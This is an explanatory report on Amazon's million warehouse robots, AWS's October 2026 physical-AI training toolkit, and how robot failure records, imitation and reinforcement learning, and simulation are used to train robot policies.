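# Amazon's plan to use the experience of its million robots to train new ones

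## Amazon's million robots and what they do

Amazon, the American online retailer, keeps more than a million robots in the warehouses where it stores, packs and sorts its customers' orders. Most are low, wheeled machines that carry goods across the floor. A much smaller number are fixed robotic arms that pick up a product or package and put it somewhere else. The company builds its robots in the United States and describes itself as the world's largest manufacturer and operator of mobile robots. In October 2026 its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released an open-source toolkit for training robots and said that the toolkit draws on Amazon's experience with its own. How much that experience can help a new robot depends partly on the work the existing robots do, which is mostly transport.

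### The route of an order

A fulfillment center is a warehouse where Amazon stores goods, picks them for orders and packs them. GeekWire described one near Austin, Texas, with six stories, 3,000 employees and 35 million units of stock. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a tour of another in Kent that can handle more than a million items a day. Suppose a customer orders a bottle of shampoo from one of these centers.

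The bottle is already in the building, where an employee stowed it in a pod, a movable shelving unit whose compartments hold mixed goods. It may sit next to a book and a pair of socks, because Amazon assigns goods to pods and compartments more or less at random. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a history of the robots from the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that scattering stock makes it less likely that several workstations will need the same pod at once.

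When the order comes in, a mobile robot drives under a pod that holds the bottle, lifts the pod and takes it to a picking station. (In this report, a mobile robot is a wheeled robot that carries pods, carts or packages across the warehouse floor.) Hercules, Amazon's pod carrier, can lift 1,250 pounds (about 567 kilograms). The robots have removed the walking from the job, as BTW Media points out, but a person at the station still has to find each product, take it out and scan it.

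A robotic arm makes some of these picks in a few buildings. Vulcan, which Amazon introduced in May 2025, has force sensors, so it can work in contact with the goods in a crowded compartment. It picks from the top and bottom rows of the pod, including the highest row, about 2.4 meters up, which employees need a ladder to reach. Employees pick from the middle rows and take out any items that Vulcan fails to remove. Fortune (2025) reported that the system can do much of the work in picking and stowing, two of the most common jobs in an Amazon warehouse. It is still rare. It started in Spokane, Washington, and in Hamburg in 2025, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), and Amazon expects to expand its use in 2027.

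The bottle then goes to packing, where an employee or an automated packaging machine boxes it. Robotic arms can do more of the handling from this point, because a box has a regular shape and a label, while the shampoo on its shelf may be slippery or half hidden behind the book. Robin, an arm with eight suction cups, moves packages one at a time from a conveyor to mobile robots. Cardinal, another arm, stacks packages of up to 50 pounds in carts.

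Two more types of mobile robot handle the last stage. Pegasus has a small conveyor belt on top and carries single packages. Proteus moves loaded carts and can navigate around people in unfenced areas. *Inside Amazon’s massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024) describes Pegasus robots carrying packages to the exit docks, where people loaded the truck. One robotic system in a building Del Rey toured was down at the time, and staff were working to fix it.

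Some newer centers handle the middle of this route differently. Sequoia, a storage system that Amazon opened in Houston in 2023, keeps goods in containers instead of pods. Mobile robots bring the containers to a gantry, a frame that passes them to an employee, who picks the ordered items at a height between mid-thigh and chest. Sparrow, an arm that handles single products, then gathers the leftover stock so that full containers go back into storage. Amazon says the center it opened in Shreveport, Louisiana, in late 2024 has a Sequoia five times as big as Houston's, with room for more than 30 million items. Shreveport is one of the few sites where robots help with every main stage of the work, but employees still pick the items at the workstations.

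### From Kiva Systems to the millionth robot

Amazon acquired its first robots by buying Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts startup, for $775 million in 2012. Fortune (2019) traces much of the boom in warehouse robotics to that purchase. Amazon renamed the firm Amazon Robotics and turned it into an in-house laboratory. Kiva had a single type of robot, which moved shelves. The design was clever because the robot only had to lift one kind of object, a shelving unit, while a person at a station handled the books and bottles.

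Work on a successor, Hercules, began two years later. Construction of new European warehouses had already started, and the team had to deliver the robot before they opened. Hercules was about 20 centimeters tall, a third shorter than its predecessor, which left more room for stock above it. It also had half as many parts, which made it easier to build and repair. In 2017 Amazon put Hercules into six European sites within three months. The other types of mobile robot and the arms joined the fleet in the following years.

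Amazon publishes its robot count only occasionally, and in round numbers. TheBlaze's *Amazon unveils new robots, AI to improve warehouse operations* cited a figure of more than 750,000 from the company's 2023 announcement of Sequoia. A headline on Amazon's news page gave the same number in June 2025. Less than three weeks later, the company announced its millionth robot in a statement that Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025) carried on June 30.

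| Date | Robots | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | more than 750,000 | Amazon's announcement, as TheBlaze reported it |
| June 11, 2025 | more than 750,000 | headline on Amazon's news page |
| June 30, 2025 | 1,000,000th robot deployed | statement by Amazon |
| October 2026 | more than 1 million | Scott Dresser of Amazon, as Huxiu reported |

Amazon probably kept repeating "more than 750,000" as a minimum while the actual number of robots rose. That would explain why the table shows no growth for well over a year and then an increase of a third in nineteen days. The figures therefore support growth of up to a quarter of a million robots in roughly two years, but they are too coarse to show the pace within that period.

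It is also not entirely clear whether the million refers to all the robots Amazon has ever deployed or only those still in service. The 2025 statement concerned the millionth robot deployed, which was delivered to a fulfillment center in Japan. A running total of deployments would include robots since retired. In October 2026, Dresser, Amazon's vice president of robotics, spoke of robots that the company has, which suggests that more than a million are now in service. A million robots across the 300 or more facilities in Amazon's statement would average a little over 3,000 per site.

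### What the million consists of

The best recent evidence on the make-up of the fleet comes from the same interview, which the technology news site Ars Technica published on October 12, 2026. According to Huxiu's report of it, Dresser said that most of the robots move things, and that Amazon has deployed only thousands of arms that can grasp products or packages. This fits an earlier interview on Amazon's own news site, in which Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, described more than 750,000 mobile robots and "thousands of other robotic systems" that help to move, sort, identify and package orders.

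If "thousands" means fewer than ten thousand, arms make up less than one percent of the fleet. On Amazon's earnings call of July 30, 2026, chief financial officer Brian Olsavsky said the company expected the number of its arms to more than double during 2026, and gave Cardinal and Sparrow as examples, according to VectorShift's transcript. Dresser's figure dates from October, so it presumably includes much of that year's increase. Another doubling would still leave arms a very small share of the fleet.

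Proteus, a mobile robot, features in most of Amazon's publicity about its fleet. Yet in June 2026 it worked at only 25 sites, all in the United States, and only in the dock areas, according to the Reuters report *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). A version that can work across the whole warehouse floor and take instructions in ordinary language is due in Europe in the first half of 2027.

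The mix of robot types matters more than the total number when training new robots on the experience of old ones. A robot that carries pods records positions, routes and delays, but almost nothing about how a shampoo bottle slips out of a gripper. Only the arms can provide that data, though a few thousand of them can collect a lot of it. By 2023 the Robin arms alone had handled more than two billion packages.

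Amazon stopped using one of its robotic systems, Blue Jay, within five months of unveiling it in October 2025. Blue Jay coordinated several arms in one workspace and did the work of three separate robotic stations. Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*, wrote on Amazon's news site that a building in South Carolina was already testing it in production, where it could handle about 75 percent of the types of item that Amazon stores. According to an update to the same page, dated February 25, 2026, Amazon no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, but the underlying technology would continue to support employees. The update gave no reason for the change.

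Amazon had presented Blue Jay as a product of accumulated experience. Engineers took it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more for Robin, Cardinal and Sparrow. Greenawalt credited simulation, in which engineers try out designs on a computer model of a robot and its surroundings, together with "the AI, data, and learned experiences of our current robot fleet". That phrase does not distinguish operating data, the records that robots make at work, from engineering experience, which is what people learn by building, deploying, updating and repairing them. Either could have shortened the development. But Blue Jay was not in use for long, so fast development is weak evidence that a robot will be worth keeping in service.

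### Models, training and policies

Understanding much of the rest of the subject requires a few terms from machine learning, which the example of a Robin arm facing a heap of packages can explain. The arm has a camera view of the heap and could attach its suction cups in dozens of places. Some of those grips would hold, but others would fail, perhaps because another package lies on top or the surface is creased.

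A *model* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For the heap, a useful model would take in the camera image and one proposed grip, and return the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the grip will hold. At first the parameters are arbitrary, so the estimates are useless.

*Training* adjusts the model's parameters using examples. Each example consists of the image, the grip and the outcome from one past attempt by the arm. Suppose the model estimates a 0.8 probability that a grip will hold, but the record shows that the arm dropped the package. The training program calculates which small changes to the parameters would have lowered that estimate, makes them, and moves on to the next record. After a very large number of these corrections, the estimates come close to how often such grips actually hold. The aim is for them to be accurate on new heaps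 too, since the arm will almost never encounter the same heap twice.

The model only produces estimates, so the robot also needs a *policy*, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. Amazon's engineers first wrote Robin's policies by hand. One chose packages by size and another by height. Both ran into trouble because a large package may lie under a small one, and the highest point of the heap may be the corner of an otherwise buried box. The engineers then switched to a learned policy, which uses a trained model to score the possible grips and gives priority to the most promising. In production, it did slightly better than the best hand-written rule. Some newer policies have no separate scoring step. AWS describes models that turn observations directly into motor commands.

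A model trained only on Robin's packages is of little use for anything else. A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that the first round of training usually needs no human labels, because the training targets come from the data itself. For the heap, developers could first train the model to predict the next frame in a huge collection of video of all sorts of objects, then train it further on a smaller set of Robin's own attempts. They hope that a model that can already represent edges, surfaces and overlapping objects will need fewer attempts to estimate grips well, and that another team can adapt the same model to a different job, such as spotting damaged boxes.

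Amazon has begun to use models of this kind on its robotic arms. Dresser said in October 2026 that Sparrow runs on foundation models, which help it handle the variety of loose products. Writing separate rules for each product would be impractical because the stock keeps changing.

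## What Amazon announced in October 2026

AWS's new toolkit, the AWS Physical AI Toolchain, helps other companies train their own robots. "Physical AI" is the industry's term for AI that acts in the real world through robots, autonomous vehicles and smart factories. AWS presented the toolkit on October 7, 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *AWS lance une boîte à outils open source dédiée à la robotique*, and the robotics press covered it the next day. In *Amazon ma już milion robotów*, on the Polish technology site CHIP, Łysoń (2026) cautioned readers not to expect a magic "robot brain" that they could install in a humanoid to put it to work.

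### What the toolkit contains

AWS released architecture guides that show how to connect the parts of a training system, reference code that developers can adapt, and tools that automate deployment. This list comes from 최 (2026), *AWS, 제조·물류용 '피지컬 AI 툴체인' 공개⋯엔비디아 스택 결합*, an article on the South Korean site iNews24. AWS's own introduction is subtitled "Training and Deploying Physical AI Policies on AWS at Scale", so a customer who uses the whole toolkit should end up with a policy for its own robot.

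The toolkit covers five stages: generating synthetic data, training a model, testing it in simulation, deploying it on the robot, and improving it with data from the robot's work. Suppose a refrigerator maker wants a robotic arm to fit glass shelves. Its staff guide the arm through the job many times and record each demonstration. Software then generates variations, perhaps with different lighting or a shelf at a slightly different angle. The company trains a model on both sets of examples, tests it on a simulated arm, and loads it onto the real one. If the arm later chips a shelf, the company can send the record of that attempt back to the cloud for the next round of training. The company can also use a single stage, such as simulation, and keep its existing tools for the rest.

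The parts that the press reports name come from AWS and from NVIDIA, the American chip company:

| Component | Supplier | Job in the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker | AWS | trains the models |
| Amazon EC2 | AWS | rents out the graphics processors that run simulations |
| AWS IoT Greengrass | AWS | sends finished models to the robots |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | AWS | coordinates AI agents |
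| Isaac Sim | NVIDIA | simulates the robot's surroundings |
| Isaac Lab | NVIDIA | lets a simulated robot learn by trial and error |
| GR00T | NVIDIA | provides foundation models aimed at humanoid robots |
| Cosmos | NVIDIA | generates synthetic data and virtual training worlds |

NVIDIA supplies most of the robot-specific software. The AWS services are more general, since SageMaker can train many kinds of models and Greengrass can send software to many kinds of connected devices. Nothing in the table comes directly from an Amazon warehouse robot, so anything AWS learned from those robots must be in the guides and code that connect the parts, or in improvements to the cloud services, which Amazon's robot business also uses.

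Łysoń and 최 both describe the toolkit as open, but neither names its license. A company that wants to sell a robot built with the code would need to check the license, because some open-source licenses let it keep its changes private and others require it to publish them when it distributes the product. The license on AWS's code also wouldn't cover the NVIDIA programs the customer uses, which have their own terms, or AWS's cloud services, which AWS charges for.

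The toolkit is intended for developers working on anything from humanoid robots to self-driving vehicles and factory automation. Le Fil Robotique's *AWS lance une boîte à outils open source d'IA physique* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in the trade publication The Robot Report, says the toolkit is not tied to particular hardware, so it should also work with arms and wheeled robots. Sri Elaprolu, who directs the Frontier AI Science and Engineering team at AWS, called it an "easy button" that spares developers from managing computing infrastructure. He told reporters in December that it was only one way to develop robots on AWS. It suits companies that have not yet settled on a technical approach, while more experienced ones may prefer to choose their own chips and simulation methods.

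### What a customer must still supply

The refrigerator maker would still have to buy the arm and the computer that controls it. Elaprolu recommended training and simulating in the cloud, where a company can rent a lot of computing power for a short time, but keeping real-time movement and safety responses on the robot, because a signal from a distant data center could arrive too late to stop an arm from hitting someone. A company expanding from one robot to 10,000 would also have to make or buy the additional robots. Elaprolu said AWS can take over much of the computing behind a growing fleet, but the hardware can't be expanded automatically.

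The customer also has to adapt the model to its own site. Elaprolu gave the example of a hotel robot, whose developers may have to tune even one of the most advanced models available to the hotel's interior, its conditions and the robot's tasks. *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026), the Chinese technology site 智东西's account of his December briefing, also reports a warning that running a large model may become very expensive if a growing number of robots depend on it, so the company may need a smaller one.

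Data from the real world is harder to obtain than computing power. Developers of language models could start with the large amount of text on the internet, but no comparable collection of robot data exists. AWS's approach is to supplement a limited set of real recordings with simulation and synthetic examples. Config, a South Korean company that uses AWS, combines all three to produce training data for robots. The approach still requires real recordings, and it is subject to the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. For example, a real glass shelf might be slightly more slippery than the simulated one, or the arm's motor might respond slightly later. Łysoń considers this gap one of the approach's main limits.

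### Three meanings of "using the robots' experience"

Headlines about the toolkit gave rather different impressions of what Amazon is doing with its million robots. Łysoń's said that Amazon wants to use their experience to teach more robots. Boero (2026), in *Amazon partage avec les entreprises les outils*, an article on the French site Clubic, wrote of tools inspired by them. There are at least three things Amazon could be doing:

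- applying its engineering experience to tools for other companies
- training its own next robots on operating data
- pooling the data from all its robots in one model

The evidence for the first is good. AWS says that it drew lessons for the toolkit from Amazon's robots, and Łysoń specifies that these came from deploying, updating, coordinating and maintaining them. In a briefing during AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas, Elaprolu said that several generations of Amazon robots had taught AWS which computing hardware suits which task and which methods of distillation work best. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, so that it can run on the robot's own computer. AWS now offers this knowledge to customers along with the cloud services that Amazon's robots use. It could save a robot maker from renting unsuitable processors, for example, or from spending months on a small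 model that proves too inaccurate.

AWS staff pass on some of the experience by working with customers. AWS runs an eight-week program for robotics startups with NVIDIA and MassRobotics, and MassRobotics manages it. Participants get AWS credits and help from AWS scientists and engineers. Seventeen startups took part in the first two rounds, and the third begins in January 2027. *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI* (Stevens, 2026) describes AWS experts working in customers' laboratories to help turn prototypes into robots that operate safely in the real world. This may pass on engineering experience better than publishing code, since an engineer can look at a customer's robot and recognize a problem Amazon has already had.

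It is less clear how much the warehouses contributed to the toolkit itself. Elaprolu's examples, processors and distillation, concern computing more than robotics. AWS had already published a reference architecture, a general plan for connecting a system's parts, that combined its cloud with NVIDIA's Isaac software. Microsoft's *Physical AI Toolchain* is also open source and has almost the same name. Its *Repository Architecture* shows that the toolchain connects NVIDIA's Isaac Lab to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft has no warehouse fleet like Amazon's, so a company evidently doesn't need one to assemble such a toolkit. Amazon's experience may still have made the AWS version easier to use or more reliable. A fair test would give similar teams the same robot and task, and compare how long they took with each toolkit.

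Lessons from warehouses may also be less useful elsewhere. Amazon controls the layout of its buildings and trains the people who work near the robots. Elaprolu contrasted this with the conditions facing Telexistence, a Japanese company that he said had more than 300 humanoid robots in convenience stores. Robots in a shop have to react faster, and their operators can tolerate fewer failures.

Amazon trains its own robots on operating data. Robin's learned policy, for example, relies on records of the arm's past attempts. The October announcement is not evidence of this practice, though. The toolkit's improvement stage uses the same general method, but with records from the customer's robots. If the refrigerator maker's arm gets better at fitting shelves over a year, it will have learned from its own mistakes and those of similar arms in the same factory. This could happen without any of Amazon's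 warehouse data.

Łysoń points out that Amazon does not claim to have built a single model trained on all its robots' records. Such a model would be awkward to build because so few of the robots handle goods. The toolkit does not resolve the research question of whether records from mobile robots and arms could be useful in one model.

A remark by Ozgur Tohumcu, AWS's global general manager for automotive and manufacturing, at an industry summit in October 2026 could still suggest pooling. According to 智东西's *物理AI如何跨过规模化的坎？* (2026), he considers sharing experience among robots, and copying their abilities across a global network, more valuable than what any one machine learns. But robots can share experience without a common model for every type. If one Robin arm keeps dropping a certain kind of padded envelope, engineers can add its failures to the training data and install the improved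 model on all the other Robins without involving the mobile robots. Tohumcu's remark fits this arrangement at least as well as it fits a single model, and he was speaking about what makes automation work across many factories.

AWS has used similar language about a customer, the robot maker NEURA. In Robotics 24/7's *NEURA Robotics, AWS enter strategic collaboration to accelerate physical AI at scale*, an AWS vice president said AWS would enable "real-time intelligence sharing" across NEURA's entire fleet. NEURA's robots would share with one another, and AWS would provide the cloud infrastructure.

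### What AWS did not include

The contents list includes guides, code and deployment tools, but no recordings from Amazon's warehouses, not even a small sample of Robin's records, and no model trained on such recordings. AWS could have said outright that customers receive no warehouse data, since some of the headlines might lead them to expect it. In the system AWS describes, the customer's robots send operating data to storage that the customer rents from AWS.

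AWS also gave no performance figures and named no customer using the complete toolkit in production, according to Le Fil Robotique. It had not said who the first such customers would be or when they would start. Such gaps are common when a product launches, but they leave a company with no measured reason to choose this toolkit over its own tools. AWS could usefully report the time from first demonstration to a working robot, with and without the toolkit, or the share of policies that pass in simulation and then fail on the real machine.

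Customers may also want to know how long AWS will support the system. In 2025, AWS closed RoboMaker, its service for simulating robots in the cloud. Elaprolu described RoboMaker as one of several components of AWS's robotics business, and the new toolkit does not directly replace it. Open code offers some protection because customers can keep and modify a copy. But if AWS withdrew one of the underlying cloud services, customers would have to find a substitute and rewrite the parts that depended on it.

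### AWS's interest and its customers' readiness

AWS has a commercial reason to give the code away, because almost every stage uses computing power or storage that it sells. After the fifth stage, the customer returns to the second to train again. Elaprolu expects simulation, training and synthetic data to increase demand for SageMaker, EC2 and S3, AWS's storage service, as more companies use robots. A fleet that records video all day would need a lot of storage. Uwem Ukpong, an AWS vice president, said AWS built the toolkit so that companies could put more effort into innovation and less into infrastructure.

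AWS also wants robotics companies to use Trainium, the AI chip it designs. Elaprolu said that some developers of world models, which predict how a scene will change, have begun to move to Trainium. He said its effective performance is in some cases 30 to 50 percent higher than that of comparable hardware. AWS relies on NVIDIA for much of the toolkit's robotics software while promoting a chip that competes with NVIDIA's, and it can earn money from customers who choose either chip.

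Demand may come more slowly than AWS would like. Boero reported that barely 14 percent of startups in the field think most companies are ready to adopt such robots. The figure may come from *Built in Europe: What 500 Founders Tell Us About Scaling Physical AI*, which AWS published from research it conducted with the firm Strand Partners. If so, only about 70 of the 500 founders thought most companies were ready. Startups have some reason to exaggerate demand for their products, which makes the low figure more striking. But a founder with disappointing sales may find it easier to blame unprepared customers than an unreliable robot, and we can't tell from the figure which is at fault.

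AWS opened its introduction to the toolkit with the more encouraging figure that 79 percent of organizations are already engaging with physical AI. The figure comes from a study by the consulting firm Capgemini, whose announcement, *Two-thirds of organizations rate physical AI as a high priority* (2026), adds that 27 percent are deploying or scaling it. Roughly two thirds of the organizations engaging with physical AI had therefore not reached that stage. Tohumcu described one reason they might take a while: a system that works in one factory meets different procedures and management habits in the next, where employees do not yet trust it.

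## How a robot's working records are used in training

The last stage of the AWS toolkit feeds records of a robot's work back into training. For example, a robotic arm with a two-fingered gripper might try to lift a tall, transparent, half-kilogram bottle of a kind it has never handled, and the bottle might slip out as the arm starts to lift. This failure should lead to a better policy, but only after engineers have recorded the attempt, chosen it from many others, trained a new model and tested it.

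### Recording the attempt

In AWS's published guidance for robot makers, the robot's onboard computer runs the policy and collects sensor data at the same time. A useful record of the dropped bottle contains the camera images, the commands the policy sent to the motors, the measured joint angles and finger forces, and the outcome. A related AWS design sends video and sensor measurements to storage by separate routes.

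The parts of the record need timestamps from a common clock. If the camera's timestamps ran a tenth of a second late, the training program would pair each image with a command that the policy issued a tenth of a second after the image was taken. A policy trained on such pairs would learn to close the robot's fingers at the wrong moment.

The arm can detect a dropped item by itself because the load on its wrist suddenly falls. But if the gripper lifts two bottles at once or cracks a cap, the arm may log a success, and nobody notices until an employee packs the order. The operator then has to trace the employee's report back to the right attempt, or the mistake will enter the training data as a good example.

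### Imitation and reinforcement learning

What the record is good for depends on how the policy learns. In *imitation learning*, the policy learns to copy demonstrations, usually by a person who guides the arm by remote control. Call what the robot senses at one moment the observation, o, and what it does next the action, a. Given N recorded pairs, training looks for the parameters θ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

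L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ)

Here π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ) is the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action after observation i, and Σ means adding up over all the pairs. If the demonstrator gripped the bottle around the middle, a policy that gives this action a probability of 0.2 gets a penalty of 1.61, while one that gives it 0.8 gets 0.22. Lowering the average penalty therefore makes the policy behave more like the demonstrator.

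Imitation learning needs observations paired with good actions. It doesn't need a score for each outcome, but someone has to make sure the demonstrations are worth copying. A robot arm's own successful picks can also serve as demonstrations, although copying them mostly makes a policy more consistent at tasks it could already do.

In *reinforcement learning*, the policy improves by trial and error. A program written by the engineers gives a reward, which is just a number, after each action. Training looks for the parameters that make the expected total as large as possible:

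J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The r's are the rewards after successive actions, and E is the average over all the attempts that a policy with parameters θ might make. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is 1 when the bottle lands in its container and 0 at every other moment, and γ is 0.99. A success after 50 actions is then worth about 0.61, a success after 100 actions is worth about 0.37, and a drop is worth nothing, so training favors policies that succeed quickly. The formula includes only what the engineers put into the reward, so training won't favor gentle policies unless they also subtract something for excessive force.

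Reinforcement learning needs records of the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation, from failed attempts as well as successful ones. The policy can produce these records itself by acting, usually in simulation, or training can use a log of past work. Anyscale, a company that sells software for running AI programs on many computers, calls the first method online and the second offline. Offline training is safer because it doesn't risk breaking bottles, but the log contains only the outcome of the grip the arm tried. If the new policy would grip the bottle lower down, the log doesn't show whether that would have worked.

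A model learns little about failure from a log that contains only successes. A model like Robin's estimates the probability that a grip will hold. If every grip in its training data held, it could achieve a perfect score on that data by always predicting 1, even for a grip on a loose cap. If the log contains no grips on caps, that could mean that such grips fail or that the arm never tried one, and only recorded failures can distinguish the two.

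Imitation learning has a related weakness. A skilled demonstrator rarely lets a bottle slip halfway out of the gripper, so the demonstrations rarely show how to rescue one. A small error by the policy may then put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, and lead to a larger error. Developers can add demonstrations of recovery or study failures. The research dataset *RoboMIND* includes 5,000 failed attempts by real robots, each with a detailed description of the cause, for use in correcting policies.

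### Choosing and labeling the failures

A large fleet would produce far more failures than people could examine. Consider an illustration with invented figures, which are not Amazon's:

- 1,000 arms making 10,000 picks a day each make 10 million picks.
- If 6 percent fail, the day's log contains 600,000 failures.
- If people review 1 percent of those, they look at 6,000 cases.

At two minutes a case, the 6,000 would take 200 hours, a day's work for 25 people. Reviewing every failure would take 2,500.

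The simplest way to choose the 6,000 is at random. A random sample shows how common each kind of failure is, but many of the cases will be nearly identical, and rare kinds will be missing. Suppose one failure in 10,000 involves a leaking bottle. The fleet would have 60 of these a day, but on more than half of all days a random sample would contain none.

The alternative is to let a program group similar failures and then take some from each group. NVIDIA's Spatial Intelligence Lab tested such a method, called MOSAIC, on driving data. It groups video clips, ranks them, and decides how many to take from each group based on how much that group improves the model. NVIDIA found that when the groups were based on written captions, MOSAIC needed 61 percent fewer clips to match the performance that random selection reached with 1,600, and 52 percent fewer to match what it reached with 2,400. The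 saving would differ for failed picks if they are more or less repetitive than traffic.

The model's own estimates can also help. A grip that the model rated at 0.95 and that then failed is more informative than one it rated at 0.3, because the first reveals a mistake in the model and the second was only a risky attempt. One sensible way to divide the 6,000 would be:

| Cases | Selection | Purpose |
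|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at random from all failures | estimating how common each cause is |
| 4,000 | spread over groups of similar failures | covering many causes with few near copies |
| 1,000 | confident estimates that proved wrong, and failures that did damage | finding the model's worst mistakes |

A thousand random cases are enough for a rough estimate. A cause behind 10 percent of all failures would make up between 8 and 12 percent of most such samples. The team should not calculate failure rates from the other 5,000, because it picked them for being unusual.

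Robots can do some of this sorting before they send anything. Stevens reported that Alla Simoneau, who leads work on physical AI in AWS's forward-deployed engineering team, described an arrangement in which the robot handles routine decisions and unusual cases go to the cloud for retraining. Łysoń sees the most potential in this part of the toolkit, which sends back situations that the original training did not cover. But an arm that sends only what it flags as unusual will leave out the mistakes it did not detect, so it should also send a small random sample of ordinary picks.

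The reviewers label each case with a cause, such as too weak a grip, a badly placed finger or a faulty sensor. If the policy takes instructions in words, they also have to check the wording. Label Studio, which makes software for this work, gives the example of a robot that picks up a red cup after the instruction "pick up the cup". The record looks correct, but the instruction is ambiguous if there are two cups on the table.

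AI can do some of the reviewing. *Build Training-Ready Physical AI Datasets with Two Prompts in NVIDIA Cosmos* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a process in which a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, organizes the selection, alteration and labeling of recordings. People could then review more than 1 percent of the recordings, or check a sample of the automatic labels instead.

### Practice in simulation and the sim-to-real gap

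Even a well-chosen set of failures may include only a few tall, transparent bottles. Engineers can put a model of the bottle into a simulation, which is cheaper than having the arm drop thousands of real ones. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab can simulate thousands of robots at once on one or more graphics processors, according to *Scale Robot Reinforcement Learning with NVIDIA Isaac Lab on Amazon SageMaker AI* (2026), on a site run by HKU SPACE, the University of Hong Kong's school of continuing education.

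Simulated examples also come with labels. Because the program placed the bottle, it can supply the exact distance to the camera, the bottle's outline in the image and the action that goes with it. AWS's *Sim-to-Real and Real-to-Sim* recommends filtering these examples before training, because some will be physically impossible, such as a bottle that overlaps with the shelf.

The policy then has to work on a real arm, and here the sim-to-real gap appears. Friction is one cause. To hold the bottle between two fingers, each pressing with force F, the gripper needs

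2μF ≥ mg

where m is the bottle's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 meters per second squared), and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the surfaces grip each other. If μ is 0.5 in the simulation, each finger has to press with 4.9 newtons, and a policy might settle on 6 to be safe. But if condensation on the real bottle lowers μ to 0.3, the fingers need about 8.2 newtons, and the bottle falls. The policy did nothing wrong by the standards of the simulation.

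Motor delay causes position errors. If the real motor responds 40 milliseconds later than the simulated one, a gripper approaching at half a meter per second overshoots by two centimeters, which is enough to knock over a narrow bottle.

A transparent bottle is visible to a camera largely through its reflections, which move when the light comes from another direction. A policy trained under one simulated lamp may therefore misjudge where the bottle is. AWS says the general problem is that a model trained on clean simulated data learns to exploit that cleanness, which real cameras and motors don't provide.

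The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, in which the simulation changes its settings from one attempt to the next. NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Real Strategy 1*, part of a course that uses a small robotic arm, lists settings to vary, including friction, motor delay, object mass, camera position, and the direction, strength and color of the light. Suppose the program picks μ at random, with equal probability, from the range 0.2 to 0.8. A grip of 6 newtons then fails whenever μ is below 0.41, which happens in about a third of the simulated attempts. Training therefore pushes the policy toward a firmer grip, or toward tightening the fingers when the bottle starts to slide. Nobody has to know the real bottle's friction exactly, as long as it lies within the range.

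A very wide range can produce a policy that works throughout the simulation but handles ordinary goods badly. At a μ of 0.2, for example, the fingers would have to press with more than 12 newtons, and a policy that always pressed that hard might crush a thin bottle. Randomization also covers only what engineers explicitly choose to vary, as NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Real Strategy 3* points out. If they don't think to include condensation, the policy will train only on dry bottles.

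Operating data helps correct the simulation. AWS gives the example of an arm that fits gears together. Its force sensors may show that real friction is higher than in the simulation, or that the parts vary more in size. Engineers can then retrain the model on the real measurements and update the simulation, so that the next policy trains under more realistic conditions. Similarly, they can estimate the bottle's friction from the force at which it began to slip, and use that estimate from one well-recorded failure in thousands of simulated attempts.

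NVIDIA reports that training on a small set of real demonstrations mixed with a large amount of simulated data gave an average success rate 38 percent higher than training on real data alone. A simulation can also copy a remote operator's movements while the real arm performs them, so that each demonstration produces both a real recording and a simulated one. Software can then generate variations of the simulated recording.

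### Changing the look of real recordings: the Config test

Software can also change only the appearance of a real recording. The arm and the bottle still move as they did in the original, so the physics is right, but a white table might become brown, or daylight might become yellow lamplight. The best-known result in AWS's publicity for this technique comes from Config, the South Korean data company. In May 2026, Config had nearly 300 employees collecting and processing recordings in Seoul and Hanoi, according to Wowtale (2026), a news site about Korean startups. By August it had more than 200,000 hours of data and was adding about 20,000 hours a month.

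Even this collection lacked variety, because each new combination of light, table and object could require people to record more demonstrations. AWS and Config therefore adapted Cosmos-Transfer2.5, an NVIDIA model that alters video, to show existing demonstrations under different lighting and on different surfaces. According to SiliconANGLE's *Physical AI’s moment has arrived* (2026), the system had to preserve the object's position, the recorded actions, the gripper's appearance and the consistency between frames. The altered video keeps the original actions as its labels, so if the bottle moved three centimeters in the picture, the example would train the arm to miss it.

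Config then tested policies in conditions that differed from those in the training data. Adding the altered recordings raised the success rate from 8.3 percent to 75 percent.

SiliconANGLE does not report the task or the number of trials. The percentages are consistent with 12 trials for each policy, since one success in 12 is 8.3 percent and nine in 12 is 75 percent, but 24 or 36 trials could produce the same figures, so 12 is only a guess. Even with 12 trials each, chance would be a poor explanation for such a large difference. The size of the improvement would be very uncertain, however, because nine successes in 12 are compatible with a true success rate from about 43 to 95 percent.

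The low starting point suggests that the first policy depended heavily on how its training scenes looked. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that policies trained on visually uniform data can learn shortcuts. If every demonstration took place on a white table, for example, the policy may rely on the white background to locate the bottle. Altered recordings break that connection by pairing the same action with many backgrounds.

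Repainted videos can't show a robot physical differences, such as a heavier or more slippery bottle, so the test is no evidence about those. A new table color also doesn't cover every visual difference. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) lists camera position, table height, lighting and texture as factors, and argues that varying only one kind is not enough once scenes become diverse. A success rate of 75 percent would also be far too low for a warehouse, because a person would have to help with one bottle in four.

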